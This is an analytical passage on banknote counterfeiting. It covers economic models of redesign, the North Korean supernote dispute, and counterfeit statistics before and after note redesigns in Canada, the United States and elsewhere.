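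The model uses these symbols, with all chances measured per meeting:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | Chance of meeting a seller who has the right good |
| g, b, n | Chance that a seller meets a suitable buyer with a genuine old note, a fake or a new note |
| S | Chance of meeting a government agent |
| u | Benefit from one purchase |
| c | Cost of making another fake |
| ρ | Rate at which traders discount the future |
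| V₀ | Value of holding a good to sell |
| V_B | Value of holding a fake |

For a trader who always replaces a confiscated fake, the value of holding one satisfies

ρV_B = k(V₀ + u − V_B) − Sc

The first part is the expected gain from spending the fake, and Sc is the expected cost of replacing it. Before the new note comes out, counterfeiting continues as long as V_B is greater than c.

Once agents have exchanged all the genuine old notes, every remaining old note must be a fake, and sellers know it. They may still accept one if genuine money is so scarce that waiting for a buyer with a new note would be worse. This happens when

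c < (ρ + k)ku ÷ ((ρ + n + k)S)

Counterfeiting can survive the new note only if both conditions hold. More frequent confiscation makes each of them harder to meet.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the new note can make. Let ρ be 0.01, let k, g and n each be 0.1, and let b be 0.02. A purchase is worth 1 and a fake costs 3 to make. A fake can be worth more than one purchase because it lets its owner go on trading. Without a new note, counterfeiting stops paying only if at least 5.2 percent of meetings are with government agents. With the new note, counterfeiting must eventually end if that share is above about 1.7 percent. The new note cuts the enforcement needed by two thirds, but some enforcement is still necessary. Green and Weber reach the same general conclusion.

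The model has three possible outcomes. Counterfeiting may continue at its old level, with sellers knowingly accepting fakes. Everyone may refuse old notes as soon as the new ones appear, because they expect everyone else to refuse them. Or people may keep accepting old notes while the genuine ones gradually disappear, until making new fakes is no longer profitable.

In a simulation of the gradual outcome, the number of fakes stayed constant until period 426 and then fell sharply. Green and Weber therefore warned against judging the new $100 a failure too soon. Their advice is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to assess, because for 425 periods no one could tell from the number of fakes whether it was working.

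The gradual outcome also suited American foreign policy. Old $100 notes made up more than a quarter of the real value of all the money in Russia at the start of 1996. If people there had suddenly refused them, Russia's money supply would have shrunk more abruptly than America's did at the beginning of the Great Depression.

The model is least realistic about enforcement. In the model, the trader who loses a fake also decides whether to make another, so confiscation directly discourages counterfeiting. In reality, the loser is usually a shopkeeper who has never made a fake. Confiscation may teach the shopkeeper to check more carefully, but the counterfeiter has already been paid. The model also assumes that traders can't recognise any fake old notes and that nobody can counterfeit the new ones. It is good evidence that honouring old notes doesn't have to ruin a redesign, but not that the American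 policy would work in practice.

### Honouring old notes or ending their use

The United States has never recalled a note, and all notes issued since 1861 keep their full face value. In 2005 Roger Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, said that people could use the new $10 and every earlier design in everyday transactions. This policy protects people who save in dollars, many of them in countries where exchanging old notes would be difficult. It also lets counterfeiters choose which of several designs to copy.

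Britain withdraws its old notes. After Nazi Germany counterfeited British money during the Second World War, the Bank of England had to withdraw notes on a large scale, and it didn't issue anything larger than £5 again until the mid-1960s, according to Croaking Cassandra's blog post *Monopoly money* (2015). In more recent withdrawals, the Bank has announced the date well in advance. Its paper £20 and £50 notes stopped being legal tender at the end of September 2022, but the Bank still exchanges them at face value. So shops can refuse an old note without its owner losing the money, and anyone who brings a fake to the Bank has to get it past experts.

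Jamaica made a similar change more recently, introducing polymer notes in June 2023 and ending the legal tender status of its old cotton notes on July 1, 2025. In 2025 the Bank of Jamaica detected 380 fake cotton notes and 69 fake polymer ones, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Counterfeiters target Jamaica's plastic banknotes* (2026). Cotton notes accounted for 85 percent of the fakes, although by the end of the year they made up only 3.2 percent of the value in circulation. This is consistent with counterfeiters preferring the weaker design. The deadline may have exaggerated the difference, though, because people hurrying to get rid of their cotton notes would also have brought old fakes to the banks.

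The number of fake polymer notes rose from 19 in 2024 to 69 in 2025. The number is still very small, but the rise may be an early sign that counterfeiters are switching to polymer now that they can't easily spend fake cotton notes. Figures for 2026 should be more informative, since cotton notes will have been out of use for the whole year.

The British method seems the best choice for a currency that people mostly use in its own country. It keeps old fakes from being spent in shops without taking away anyone's savings. It would be much harder to use for the dollar, because a saver in a country without easy access to an American bank might have no practical way to exchange an old $100 note. The fear of being left with notes they can't exchange could also make people trust the dollar less.

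### When a harder note is worth the cost

An issuer may also decide that a better note isn't worth paying for. *A model of money counterfeits* (Lengwiler, 1997) treats this as a game between a central bank and a counterfeiter. The central bank chooses the design that minimises production costs plus the public's expected losses from fakes, and the counterfeiter then tries to earn as much as possible. The result is either no counterfeiting or a lot of it, depending on the note's face value and other conditions.

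A simplified example shows why the issuer might go to extremes. Suppose a country prints 100 million notes, and a feature that would stop counterfeiting completely costs an extra two cents per note, or $2 million in all. Without the feature, a counterfeiter would pass 50,000 fakes. The feature is worth paying for if the note's face value is more than

$2,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $40

The issuer should protect a $50 note but not a $20 note. A one-cent feature that made forging a little harder but still profitable might be the worst choice, because the issuer would pay for it and the public would still lose money to fakes. Two cents is a substantial addition, since US notes cost an average of about seven cents each to make in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Program Summary by Budget Activity*.

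Real currencies don't divide this neatly. The euro has a low but steady level of counterfeiting, probably because it faces many counterfeiters with different skills and costs, and a feature that stops an amateur with a printer may not stop a professional. Face value is also a less reliable guide than it used to be to how much protection a note needs. Cheap printers made small notes worth copying, and the Bank of Canada concluded from its experience with the $5 and $10 that they needed the same protection as larger ones. The United States, however, has left the $1 and $2 out of every recent redesign because counterfeiters show little interest in them, and the law also forbids it to redesign the $1.

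## Counterfeits attributed to a state: the supernotes

In December 1989 a cash handler in the Philippines detected a counterfeit $100 note by the feel of its paper, according to Route Fifty's *Secret Service stays on the trail of funny money* (2006). The fake was so good that investigators called it the supernote. The US government says that North Korea made it and its many successors. North Korea denies this, and some European police and banknote specialists doubt that the country had the means to make them.

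### A fake made like the original

Most professional counterfeiters use offset presses, but the supernote's makers used intaglio, as the Bureau of Engraving and Printing does, so their notes had raised ink. *Statement of Michael Merritt* (2006), Secret Service testimony to the US Senate, describes paper similar to the genuine kind, with red and blue fibres, a security thread and a watermark. Bender, a German journalist who has written a book on banknote printing, adds in *The Mystery of the Supernotes* (2007) that the paper had the right mix of 75 percent cotton and 25 percent linen, which only the United States uses.

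Judson and Porter think good paper is what counterfeiters most need to make high-quality notes, because cashiers and bank tellers often rely on touch. A note with raised ink on the right paper is likely to pass the check that cashiers use most.

The supernote was a family of fake $100 and $50 notes. By 2006 the Secret Service had found copies of the old $100 with the small portrait and of the 1996 design, including notes marked Series 2003. The Swiss federal police counted 19 versions (Hall, 2007, *Swiss authorities question U.S. counterfeiting charges against North Korea*). Both Bender and the Swiss police were struck by how closely the versions followed changes in the genuine notes. But the United States improved the security of the $100 only twice in that period, in the 1990 and 1996 series, so most of the 19 versions can't have been responses to new security features. Merritt said new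 versions corrected flaws that banks and police had used to spot earlier ones. Others may have copied small changes, such as new signatures.

The 1996 design added colour-shifting ink, and the counterfeiters matched that too. *Gangster Regime* (2007), a congressional staff report from the office of U.S. Rep. Ed Royce that argues the case against North Korea, says the United States had bought exclusive rights to its colour combination from the Swiss company Sicpa. North Korea bought a similar ink and, according to the report, is believed to have altered the colours. But Bender reports that a forensic laboratory found the supernote's ink identical to the American ink, which Sicpa mixes only in guarded plants in the United States. Sicpa could probably settle this, because it puts secret markers in its inks that identify the batch, but it stayed away from an Interpol conference on the supernotes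 in 2006.

### How much money was involved

By 2006 the Secret Service had seized about $50 million in supernotes. The public had accepted another $22 million, according to a Treasury report excerpted in freekorea.us' *Annual Treasury Report on Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency Abroad*. The table compares these totals with other figures from Merritt and from Judson and Porter.

| Amount | Period | $ million |
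|---|---|---|
| Supernotes passed | About 16 years | 22 |
| Supernotes seized | About 16 years | 50 |
| Colombian fakes seized | About 16 years | More than 380 |
| All fake dollars seized | Fiscal year 2005 | More than 113 |
| All fake dollars passed | Fiscal year 2005 | 61 |
| Genuine notes in circulation | End of 2005 | 759,000 |

If all the passed supernotes were $100 notes, people found about 13,750 of them a year. At the end of 2005 some 5,450 million genuine $100 notes were in circulation, by the figures in the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006). So:

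13,750 ÷ 5,450 ≈ 2.5 ppm

The true rate was probably higher, because most supernotes circulated abroad, where banks often don't report fake dollars to the Secret Service. It recorded only $4.8 million in fakes passed abroad in 2005, while Judson and Porter thought the real amount was probably similar to the $56.2 million passed in the United States. If the Secret Service missed supernotes to the same extent, the value passed over the 16 years would be

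$22 million × 56.2 ÷ 4.8 ≈ $258 million

or about $16 million a year. That is probably too high, since the Secret Service had made supernotes a top priority. Even so, it falls short of what North Korea would need for the income of $15–25 million a year cited in the Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency*, a report for the US Congress. In 2006 supernotes reportedly sold for $60 to $70 each in the Chinese border town of Dandong. At those prices, an income of $15 million would require selling at least $21 million in fakes every year.

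Merritt thought the supernotes were unlikely to harm the US economy, but they could disrupt a smaller one. After small batches turned up in Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, many banks and merchants refused all $100 notes.

### Whether the paper was genuine and banks could tell

Quercioli and Smith write that North Korea made the supernote from bleached $1 notes and that banks cannot detect it. Both statements appear to be wrong.

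Merritt called the paper "reverse-engineered". *North Korea and the Supernote Enigma* (Elich, 2008) quotes Tom Ferguson, the former director of the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, as saying that the makers weren't bleaching genuine notes and that "someone specifically made paper". The security features also suggest this. A $1 note has no watermark or security thread, so bleaching one can't produce paper with a thread that reads "USA 100". The first supernotes imitated a design without a thread, so this argument doesn't cover them. But the cash handler in the Philippines noticed something wrong with the paper, which would be a little surprising if it had come from a real dollar.

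Only some banks could detect supernotes. Merritt said that the notes often went unnoticed until they reached the Federal Reserve, but that some commercial machines could detect them and people could learn to spot them with minimal training. The U.S. Treasury found that banks and exchange houses abroad could detect even the most sophisticated fakes, usually by hand. US officials had an interest in reassuring people about the dollar, but the Swiss police, who disputed the American account of who made the notes, agreed that suitable machines caught them easily. Under ultraviolet or infrared light, stripes appeared on the fakes or their serial numbers vanished.

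Bender claims that even experts couldn't identify a supernote by sight and touch alone, which is hard to reconcile with the supernote's discovery in 1989. A trained teller or a good machine could probably catch one most of the time, but many banks probably had neither.

### The evidence against North Korea

The best evidence of North Korea's involvement concerns distribution. In 1994 police in Macau arrested North Korean trading company executives who carried diplomatic passports for depositing $250,000 in counterfeit notes. Merritt said that police in Europe and Asia caught many North Korean officials passing large quantities of supernotes in the 1990s, but that diplomatic status protected them from prosecution. The Congressional Research Service considers it confirmed that North Korea passed supernotes, whether or not it printed them.

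Possession alone doesn't show where the notes came from, or even that the carrier knew they were fake. North Korea did much of its foreign trade in cash and, according to Bender, had no modern machines for checking it. Japanese police once found 6,500 $100 notes on a North Korean freighter, only 100 of them supernotes. Those 100 could easily have come from ordinary trade, but a $250,000 deposit made up of fakes is much harder to explain that way.

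Defectors could say more about production, if they had really seen it. One former North Korean diplomat, whom Russian police caught with $30,000 in supernotes in 1998, later said he had helped make them. His arrest at least shows that he had access to the notes. Other witnesses were less convincing. Elich, who writes for a group critical of US policy towards North Korea, describes a defector who claimed to have helped design the supernote but couldn't say whose portrait was on the $100. *U.S. counterfeiting charges against N. Korea based on shaky evidence* (Hall, 2008) describes a ten-month newspaper investigation that also found the defectors' claims dubious.

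Criminal cases linked the notes to a wider network. In 2005, two undercover operations in the US netted about $4 million in suspected supernotes, and one suspect allegedly told agents that a foreign government was printing them. His claim is second-hand evidence unless he had seen the notes being printed. The same year, US prosecutors charged Sean Garland, an Irish political leader, with distributing supernotes that they said North Korea had made. Garland denied the charges and left Northern Ireland while on bail. Irish police arrested him in Dublin more than three years later, according to NK Econ Watch's *Archive for the ‘Counterfeiting’ Category*. An indictment states what prosecutors believe they can prove, so it adds little to the case against North Korea until a court tests the evidence.

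The US government also said that forensic analysis linked the notes to North Korea, but it didn't publish the analysis. A laboratory can show that two fakes came from the same plate or batch of paper, but it can connect them to a country only if it has something known to come from there, such as a captured plate or other printing from the same press. South Korean intelligence supported the accusation for the years before 1998, but reportedly told legislators in 2006 that it had no evidence of later production.

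### The case for doubt

The Swiss police argued that North Korea's printing press dated from the 1970s and that the country's own banknotes were too poor in quality for it to be making supernotes. Bender adds that the press lacked necessary equipment, that its manufacturer had stopped supplying spare parts, and that it was idle. This is the most serious objection because it concerns North Korea specifically. It would be much weaker if North Korea had a second press or outside help, but Bender calls reports of newer presses unfounded. The poor quality of the country's own banknotes is weaker evidence, since a government might put its best staff and materials into the fakes.

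The doubters also find the small number of supernotes strange. Elich calculates that an old press could print 3,000 sheets an hour with 32 notes on each:

3,000 × 32 × $100 = $9.6 million an hour

At that speed, a counterfeiter could print all $50 million of the seized notes in just over five hours. Passing them is much harder. Judson and Porter note that a victim seldom accepts a second batch of fakes from the same source, so counterfeiters must keep finding new places to spend them. They report that making and distributing a good fake $100 could cost more than $50. If supernotes sold for $60 to $70, the profit was modest, and flooding the market would have made them harder to sell.

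The objection about expense also depends on what the makers already owned. Bender says that engraving a plate costs many tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, 19 plates would have cost $1.9 million, less than the average value of supernotes seized in a year. A new press or paper mill would cost far more. But $1 million in $100 notes weighs about 10 kilograms, so all $72 million in known supernotes weighed about 720 kilograms. The makers didn't need a commercial mill to produce that much paper, though they needed at least a small test machine and people who knew how to use it.

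The Swiss police themselves said experts agreed that a government or government organisation was responsible. If the low output makes no economic sense, it is puzzling whichever government printed the notes. US officials had previously mentioned Iran, Syria and East Germany as possible makers. Bender also describes speculation in the banknote industry that the CIA printed the notes, but acknowledges that there is no proof and that such an operation would be hard to keep secret.

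North Korea is still the most plausible suspect, because its officials repeatedly carried the notes and no other government has a comparable public link to them. But the published evidence that North Korea distributed the notes is much stronger than the evidence that it printed them.

### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". It accused senior staff of accepting North Korean deposits that included counterfeit dollars and agreeing to circulate them. Depositors withdrew $132 million in six days, more than a third of the bank's funds, according to Elich. Macau's government took over the bank and froze about $25 million belonging to North Korean customers. Banks in other countries closed North Korean accounts because they were afraid of losing access to the American financial system.

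The evidence against the bank was disputed. Accountants from Ernst & Young, hired by Macau's authorities, found that the bank relied on HSBC in New York to check large dollar deposits before crediting them, and that the value of the fakes was minor. Treasury investigators nevertheless stood by the accusation and made the ban on American dealings with the bank final in March 2007. Even if the accusation was right, the bank's accounts couldn't show where the supernotes were printed.

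The action did give the United States considerable leverage. North Korea boycotted international talks on its nuclear programme for about a year, and after returning it refused to discuss disarmament until it got its money back. It received the $25 million in June 2007 and promised to punish the counterfeiters and destroy their equipment. US negotiators had suggested those steps as a way to settle the dispute, and North Korea had consistently denied state involvement, so the promise may not have been a confession. Nobody seems to have published proof that North Korea destroyed any presses.

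### When the counterfeiter has an issuer's equipment

Public features work best against people who can't make banknote paper or run an intaglio press. A government may already have this equipment to print its own currency, and police can't raid its printing works. A sharper engraving or a better watermark therefore protects less against a state than against an ordinary criminal.

The supernotes' main weakness was in a machine-readable feature. Bender finds it suspicious that makers who could handle infrared inks used them so badly that bank machines immediately rejected the notes, and wonders whether they did it on purpose. A simpler explanation may be that the forgers didn't notice the mistake, since Bender himself observes that North Korea lacked modern checking machines. A forger can check a portrait by eye but needs the right sensor to check an infrared pattern.

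US officials also tried to cut off supplies. Only a few companies sell intaglio presses, and they sell them only to governments. Sicpa stopped delivering colour-shifting ink to North Korea in early 2001 and all security inks later that year, at US officials' request. In 2005 Interpol asked the printing industry to stop selling North Korea certain equipment and supplies. The Secret Service meanwhile arrested distributors and trained about 7,800 bank employees and police officers abroad in a single year. The arrests and training could work even if North Korea was only distributing the notes, but the supply controls depended on identifying the right printer.

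When Nazi Germany counterfeited British banknotes during the Second World War, in Operation Bernhard, Britain responded by withdrawing notes on a large scale. The United States couldn't easily do the same with the $100 note. The government had promised never to recall those notes, and the U.S. Treasury estimated that people abroad held about 65 percent of them in 2005.

### Why supernotes became rarer

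Only five incidents involving supernotes came to light between 2006 and 2009, according to CoinWeek. That count may be misleading, because a single incident can involve many notes. In 2009 the State Department still reported finds in several countries, including a very large seizure in South Korea, but didn't know whether the notes were new or had been circulating for some time.

Swiss police figures also suggest a decline. Fedpol's *Falschgeldstatistik 2004*, the Swiss counterfeit statistics for that year, lists 9,100 press-printed fake $100 notes. *Falschgeldstatistik 2014* lists 1,399, but the number had risen to 2,492 in *Falschgeldstatistik 2024*. These are upper limits on the supernotes found in Switzerland, because the figures don't separate supernotes from other press-printed fakes, some of which probably came from ordinary offset presses.

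The new $100 can't explain a decline before 2010, because it didn't come out until October 2013. Arrests, supply controls and the action against Banco Delta Asia fit the timing better. But the makers may also have stopped because the profits were poor, or because North Korea wanted a nuclear agreement. CoinWeek suggests that the death of North Korean leader Kim Jong-il in 2011 may have helped end production.

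The evidence from street prices is inconclusive. In July 2007, nearly two years after the action against the bank, a South Korean newspaper reported that North Korean merchants were trading supernotes at $70 each, about the 2006 price in Dandong. If sanctions had suddenly cut the supply while demand stayed the same, the price should have risen. The merchants knew the notes were fake but used them because a $1,000 purchase would otherwise take about 600 of the largest North Korean notes.

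In November 2017 a bank in Seoul found what its counterfeit specialist called a new kind of supernote (AFP, 2017). It was dated 2006, so it imitated the design before the current one. The Express Tribune reported the specialist's estimate that making such a note would take facilities worth about $100 million. According to ETNews, the note was difficult for counterfeit detectors to catch. One note isn't enough to establish whether North Korea had resumed printing, since it may have been old stock or another producer's work.

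There seems to be no public report of a supernote that copies the 2013 design. That may be because the new features are too difficult even for a state to copy, or because nobody needs to copy them while people can still spend the older $100 notes.

Dating each version's production would be the best way to find out why the supernotes declined. If the last new version appeared before September 2005, the action against Banco Delta Asia didn't stop production. If new versions appeared regularly until then and stopped soon afterwards, sanctions would be a better explanation. New versions that continued until 2013 would suggest that the redesign was responsible. The Secret Service may be able to date the versions from its collection of counterfeits, and Sicpa's ink markers could help if the makers used Sicpa's ink. But neither has published a chronology, and the figures in Judson's 2025 study distinguish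 only between high-quality and low-quality counterfeits.

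## What redesigns achieved in Canada, the United States and the euro area

Ordinary fakes are much better documented than supernotes. Canada's central bank and police have published counts by year, by denomination and, for some years, by series. Readers can use these counts to check whether counterfeiting fell because of a new note or for some other reason. The American and euro figures are less detailed, but they cover much larger currencies.

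### Coloured notes and a foil patch

Counterfeiters began copying Canada's 1954 notes heavily after 13 years. By 1973 there were more than 950 fake $50 notes for every million genuine ones. Moxley and colleagues report that retailers were reluctant to accept the $50 for many years afterwards. The Bank of Canada responded with a multicoloured series, issued between 1969 and 1979. Each note's main colour lay over a range of tints that offset presses could not easily reproduce.

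Quercioli and Smith found that the passed rate fell from its peak by 99 percent for the $5, $10 and $20, 98 percent for the $50 and 93 percent for the $100. The coloured $20 came out in June 1970 and the coloured $100 in May 1976, and each denomination's rate peaked in the year its new note appeared or the year after. A nationwide cause, such as a police campaign, should have lowered all five rates at the same time, so the new notes are a much better explanation. The figures overstate the notes' effect a little, because a rate measured from its worst year would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

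Some of the gain came from counterfeiters turning to American money. According to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police assessment *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), Canada was a hub for counterfeiting American money in the 1970s and 1980s because the single-coloured US dollar was much easier to copy. Canadian statistics count only fake Canadian notes, so they overstate how much the coloured series reduced counterfeiting worldwide.

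The Bank of Canada put a colour-changing foil patch on notes of $20 and above from 1989, and according to Moxley and colleagues, it protected them for most of the 1990s. The total number of fakes still grew. The Bank counted 21,200 passed fakes in 1992, and Chant gives about 129,000 for 2001. Even without the 46,649 fake $100 notes found in 2001, the 2001 total is nearly four times the 1992 figure. The $5 and $10 notes had no patch, and a hurried cashier might not have looked for one on a $20.

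### The surge after 2000

Good copies of the patch appeared on $100 notes in 2001. One operation in Windsor, Ontario, eventually put about 70,000 of these fakes into circulation, according to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), a template for evidence in counterfeiting trials. At the peak, there were about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes. This led 15 percent of retailers between Windsor and Montreal to put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, and shops elsewhere followed. The fakes had a face value of $7 million, but the refusals made it harder to spend some 160 million genuine $100 notes worth $16 billion.

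The new $10 note of January 2001, which the Bank had improvised after losing its planned material, did even worse. In 2004 the rate for the $10 reached 1,292 ppm, and for the $20, still mostly an older design, it reached 601 ppm. People found 552,700 fakes of all denominations that year, 26 times as many as in 1992. (The RCMP's 2007 assessment says 648,000, but its own statistics show that this includes seized notes.)

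Counterfeiters also revived designs that the Bank had replaced long before. In 2003 and 2004, police in British Columbia investigated more than 115 people over fake $100 notes in the 1975 design. The case accounted for about $2.3 million in fakes, close to a fifth of the value passed or seized in Canada in 2004.

In early 2002 the Bank adopted a strategy to make notes more secure, educate the public, work more closely with police and prosecutors, and remove old notes faster. The new notes had a holographic stripe, a watermark, a colour-changing thread and a number that is complete only when someone holds the note up to the light.

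### Testing the striped notes

Because the Bank introduced the stripe in stages, its effect should appear at different times for different denominations. The table shows the number of passed counterfeits of each denomination, taken from the RCMP's *Currency Counterfeiting Statistics*.

| Note | Striped version issued | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2004 | 360,160 | 166,103 | 171,690 | 94,045 |
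| $50 | 2004 | 22,052 | 28,940 | 18,749 | 10,263 |
| $100 | 2004 | 33,424 | 29,068 | 15,527 | 7,003 |
| $10 | 2005 | 123,400 | 164,982 | 64,301 | 13,791 |
| $5 | November 2006 | 13,932 | 13,202 | 16,813 | 16,382 |

In 2005 fakes of the $20 fell by more than half, while fakes of the $10, which was only then getting its stripe, rose by a third. Over the next two years fakes of the $10 fell by 92 percent. The $5 got its stripe last, and there were slightly more fakes of it in 2007 than in 2004. Tougher courts or a general loss of interest in counterfeiting would not make fakes decline in the order the notes got their stripes.

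Counterfeiting of the $5, $10, $20 and $100 changed at roughly the times one would expect if the new notes caused much of the change. But fakes of the $50 rose by 31 percent in the year after it got the stripe, and fakes of the $20 stopped falling in 2006.

This test can't separate the effect of the new notes from that of the rest of the Bank's campaign. As it introduced the new $20, $50 and $100 notes in 2004, the Bank also taught shops and banks about their features and worked with commercial banks to remove the old versions. The evidence therefore supports combining a new note with training in how to check it and quick removal of the old one, but it doesn't show how well the stripe would have worked alone.

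Counts by series give a second test. At the end of 2006, 87 percent of the notes in active use had the stripe, by an estimate in the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. Nearly three quarters of the fakes imitated older notes. With an overall rate of 221 ppm that year, the rates for the two groups were roughly:

older notes: 221 × 0.75 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1,275 ppm

striped notes: 221 × 0.25 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 64 ppm

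That makes the rate for older notes 20 times as high. The true ratio was smaller, since the 87 percent is a year-end figure that leaves out the $5. If striped notes had averaged 75 percent of the total during the year, the rate for older notes would be nine times as high.

The total number of fakes fell from 552,700 in 2004 to about 141,600 in 2007, which is better evidence than this gap that the new notes reduced counterfeiting. The gap could just reflect counterfeiters' preference for the easier target. In that case, they should have moved to the striped notes as the old ones disappeared, and the total should have held steady.

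### Other explanations for the fall

The RCMP also credited dedicated police teams, public education and a boom in payment card fraud, which gave criminals an alternative to counterfeiting. The police teams can't explain the start of the decline, because the RCMP set them up in 2006, after the number of passed fakes had already fallen by 27 percent.

Police work helped reduce counterfeiting in some places. Fakes dried up in Winnipeg after police arrested a ringleader in 2005. In June 2006 police in Toronto broke up an operation to which they attributed more than $9 million in fakes. People found only $6.7 million in fakes in all of Canada that year, so the raid probably explains part of the fall in 2006 and 2007.

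Card fraud's effect on counterfeiting is harder to judge. Counterfeiting in Edmonton halved after 2005, and the RCMP saw a trend there towards credit and debit card crime. But criminals may have switched because the new notes were harder to copy, in which case the redesign was partly responsible for the fall. A decline in cash spending is a poor explanation for these years, because passed fakes fell by 74 percent in three years, and in 2007 cash was still the preferred way to pay for anything under $25.

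The RCMP said the stripe had eliminated hobbyists but professionals had found a way to copy it. This overstated the effect on hobbyists, since in one of the RCMP's own cases, from May 2007, someone in Vancouver made striped $20 and $50 notes at home with an inkjet printer. The RCMP was right about professionals. In 2008 copies of the striped $100 spread through Toronto and Montreal, and counterfeiters eventually passed more than 63,700 of them, nearly as many as in the Windsor case. About 7 percent of shops in Toronto and 8 percent in Montreal refused $50 or $100 notes.

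The overall rate kept falling anyway. It was 35 ppm in 2010, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020), below the Bank's target of fewer than 100 ppm by 2009. A national average can be low even when one denomination has a serious counterfeiting problem.

### Polymer notes

By 2010, Canada's counterfeiting rate had fallen 93 percent from its 2004 level of 470 ppm. The first polymer note came out in 2011, so the polymer series didn't cause this fall, the largest in the Canadian record. In 2014, with the whole series in circulation, the rate was 36 ppm, almost the same as in 2010.

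In 2015 passed fakes fell by 74 percent, from 62,418 to 16,445, according to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. Most of the drop was in fake $20 notes. The number of fakes made with toner, including seized ones, fell from 32,008 to 3,245 that year. The disappearance of paper notes may have contributed, but a sudden drop concentrated in one denomination and one printing method looks more like the result of one or two large counterfeiting operations ending.

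For 2016 to 2020, counts in the Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes* show which designs counterfeiters were copying.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of polymer notes | 6,474 | 16,152 | 25,675 | 28,426 | 15,777 |
| Copies of older notes | 10,828 | 6,228 | 7,195 | 4,919 | 2,890 |
| All fakes, ppm | 9.0 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 7.9 |

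By 2017, six years after the first polymer notes came out, most fakes imitated polymer notes. Counterfeiters had followed the public to the new design, which they had not done in 2006. But there were few fakes compared with 2004, and polymer seems to have kept the number low even after counterfeiters learned to imitate it.

In 2020 counterfeits of polymer notes fell by 44 percent and counterfeits of older notes by 41 percent. A better design should affect the two groups differently, so something else was responsible. The cause was probably the pandemic, which closed many of the shops where counterfeiters spend fake notes.

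The $10 is a cleaner test of redesign. In November 2018 the Bank issued a vertical polymer $10 with better security features and left the other denominations unchanged. Between 2018 and 2025 passed fakes of the $10 fell by 75 percent, from 1,561 to 395, while those of the $5, $20, $50 and $100 together rose by 31 percent. Fakes of the $10 had not been trending down in the years before the change. This is good evidence that a redesign can still work when counterfeiting is already low, though a new $100 might not do as well, because the $10 was never a very attractive target.

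The savings from longer-lasting notes justified the cost of polymer, which preventing counterfeiting losses alone would not have done. The Bank spent close to $20 million developing the series, and banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent an estimated $100 million adjusting their machines. Fakes cost the public $2.6 million in 2010, so even if polymer had stopped counterfeiting completely, it would have taken about 46 years to recover the $120 million at that rate. A polymer note costs 23 cents and lasts about four times as long as a 10-cent paper note, so it saves 17 cents over its life, and around 700 million notes would save enough to cover the $120 million. The Bank also had reason to worry about shops refusing cash, which this calculation does not include.

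### The return of the offset press

Passed fakes in Canada rose from 15,332 in 2022 to 22,478 in 2024 and 42,204 in 2025. Dividing the value of each denomination in the Bank of Canada's year-end accounts by its face value gives about 2,738 million genuine notes from $5 to $100, so the rate for 2025 was

42,204 ÷ 2,738 ≈ 15 ppm

The Bank's own figure may be slightly higher, because the Bank divides by the average number of notes during the year. The Bank's target is 30 ppm, according to its *Currency*, a review of its work in 2024. Canada is well within that target, but one more year like 2025 would bring it to the limit. The $100 is already at about 24 ppm, whereas the redesigned $10 is at 2 ppm.

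Police in Canada seized 154,622 fakes in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. Offset presses produced 121,438 of the fakes passed or seized that year, up from 65 in 2015. Over the same ten years, the share of fakes that were seized rather than passed rose from 19 to 79 percent, as one would expect if large producers with stocks for police to raid had returned. However, a few big raids can distort these figures. In British Columbia alone, seizures rose from 751 notes to 27,394 in a year. Inkjet fakes also increased sevenfold in 2025, so offset printing doesn't explain the whole increase.

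The RCMP said that the rise appeared to be continuing in 2026, according to CCentral's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026), an article for convenience store owners. The RCMP linked the rise to better printing technology and said that several other countries had seen the same thing. Better technology can't be the whole explanation, because European counterfeiters can buy the same printers, yet the number of fake euros fell by 20 percent in 2025. A trade in ready-made parts may have helped Canadian counterfeiters. In 2025 Canadian border officers seized holographic stickers from China for making fake notes.

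The Bank of Canada was already developing a new $20 in 2024, when the counterfeiting rate for that note was only about 3 ppm. Fakes of the $20 more than quadrupled in 2025. The new note is due in early 2027 and a new $5 soon after, according to the Bank's *Annual Report 2025*. If the Bank had waited for fakes to rise, the replacement would probably still be years away. But it has only begun work on the security features of the next $50 and $100, even though the $100 is the most copied note and its design dates from 2011.

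Canada's experience also raises doubts about its old 15-year redesign cycle. Heavy copying began 13 years after the 1954 notes came out, about 11 years after the foil patch was introduced, within three years of the 2001 $10 note's release and four years after the striped $100 note's. A new design every 15 years would have come too late each time. The polymer notes have done better, with a counterfeiting rate of only 15 ppm when they were 12 to 14 years old.

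### The American $100

The Federal Reserve's sorting machines provide the longest American record of suspected counterfeits. The table, from Judson's study, shows how many the machines found per million $100 notes.

| Fiscal year | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fakes per million | 56.7 | 41.3 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

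The rate fell by 87 percent in all. It fell fastest between 1996 and 2004, by about 12 percent a year, as the more secure 1996 design replaced the old one. From 2004 to 2012 it fell by 6 or 7 percent a year, and from 2012 to 2023 by about 4 percent. The timing fits the 1996 redesign well. The $100 note of 2013 made no visible difference to the trend. It may have prevented a rise, or counterfeiters may have kept copying the older notes, which Americans can still spend.

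The $50 shows why a fall in counterfeiting should not always be credited to a new design. A redesigned $50 came out in 2004, but Judson's estimate of the value of fake $50s in circulation rose from $0.3 million that year to $1.4 million in 2008, before falling to $0.4 million in 2012.

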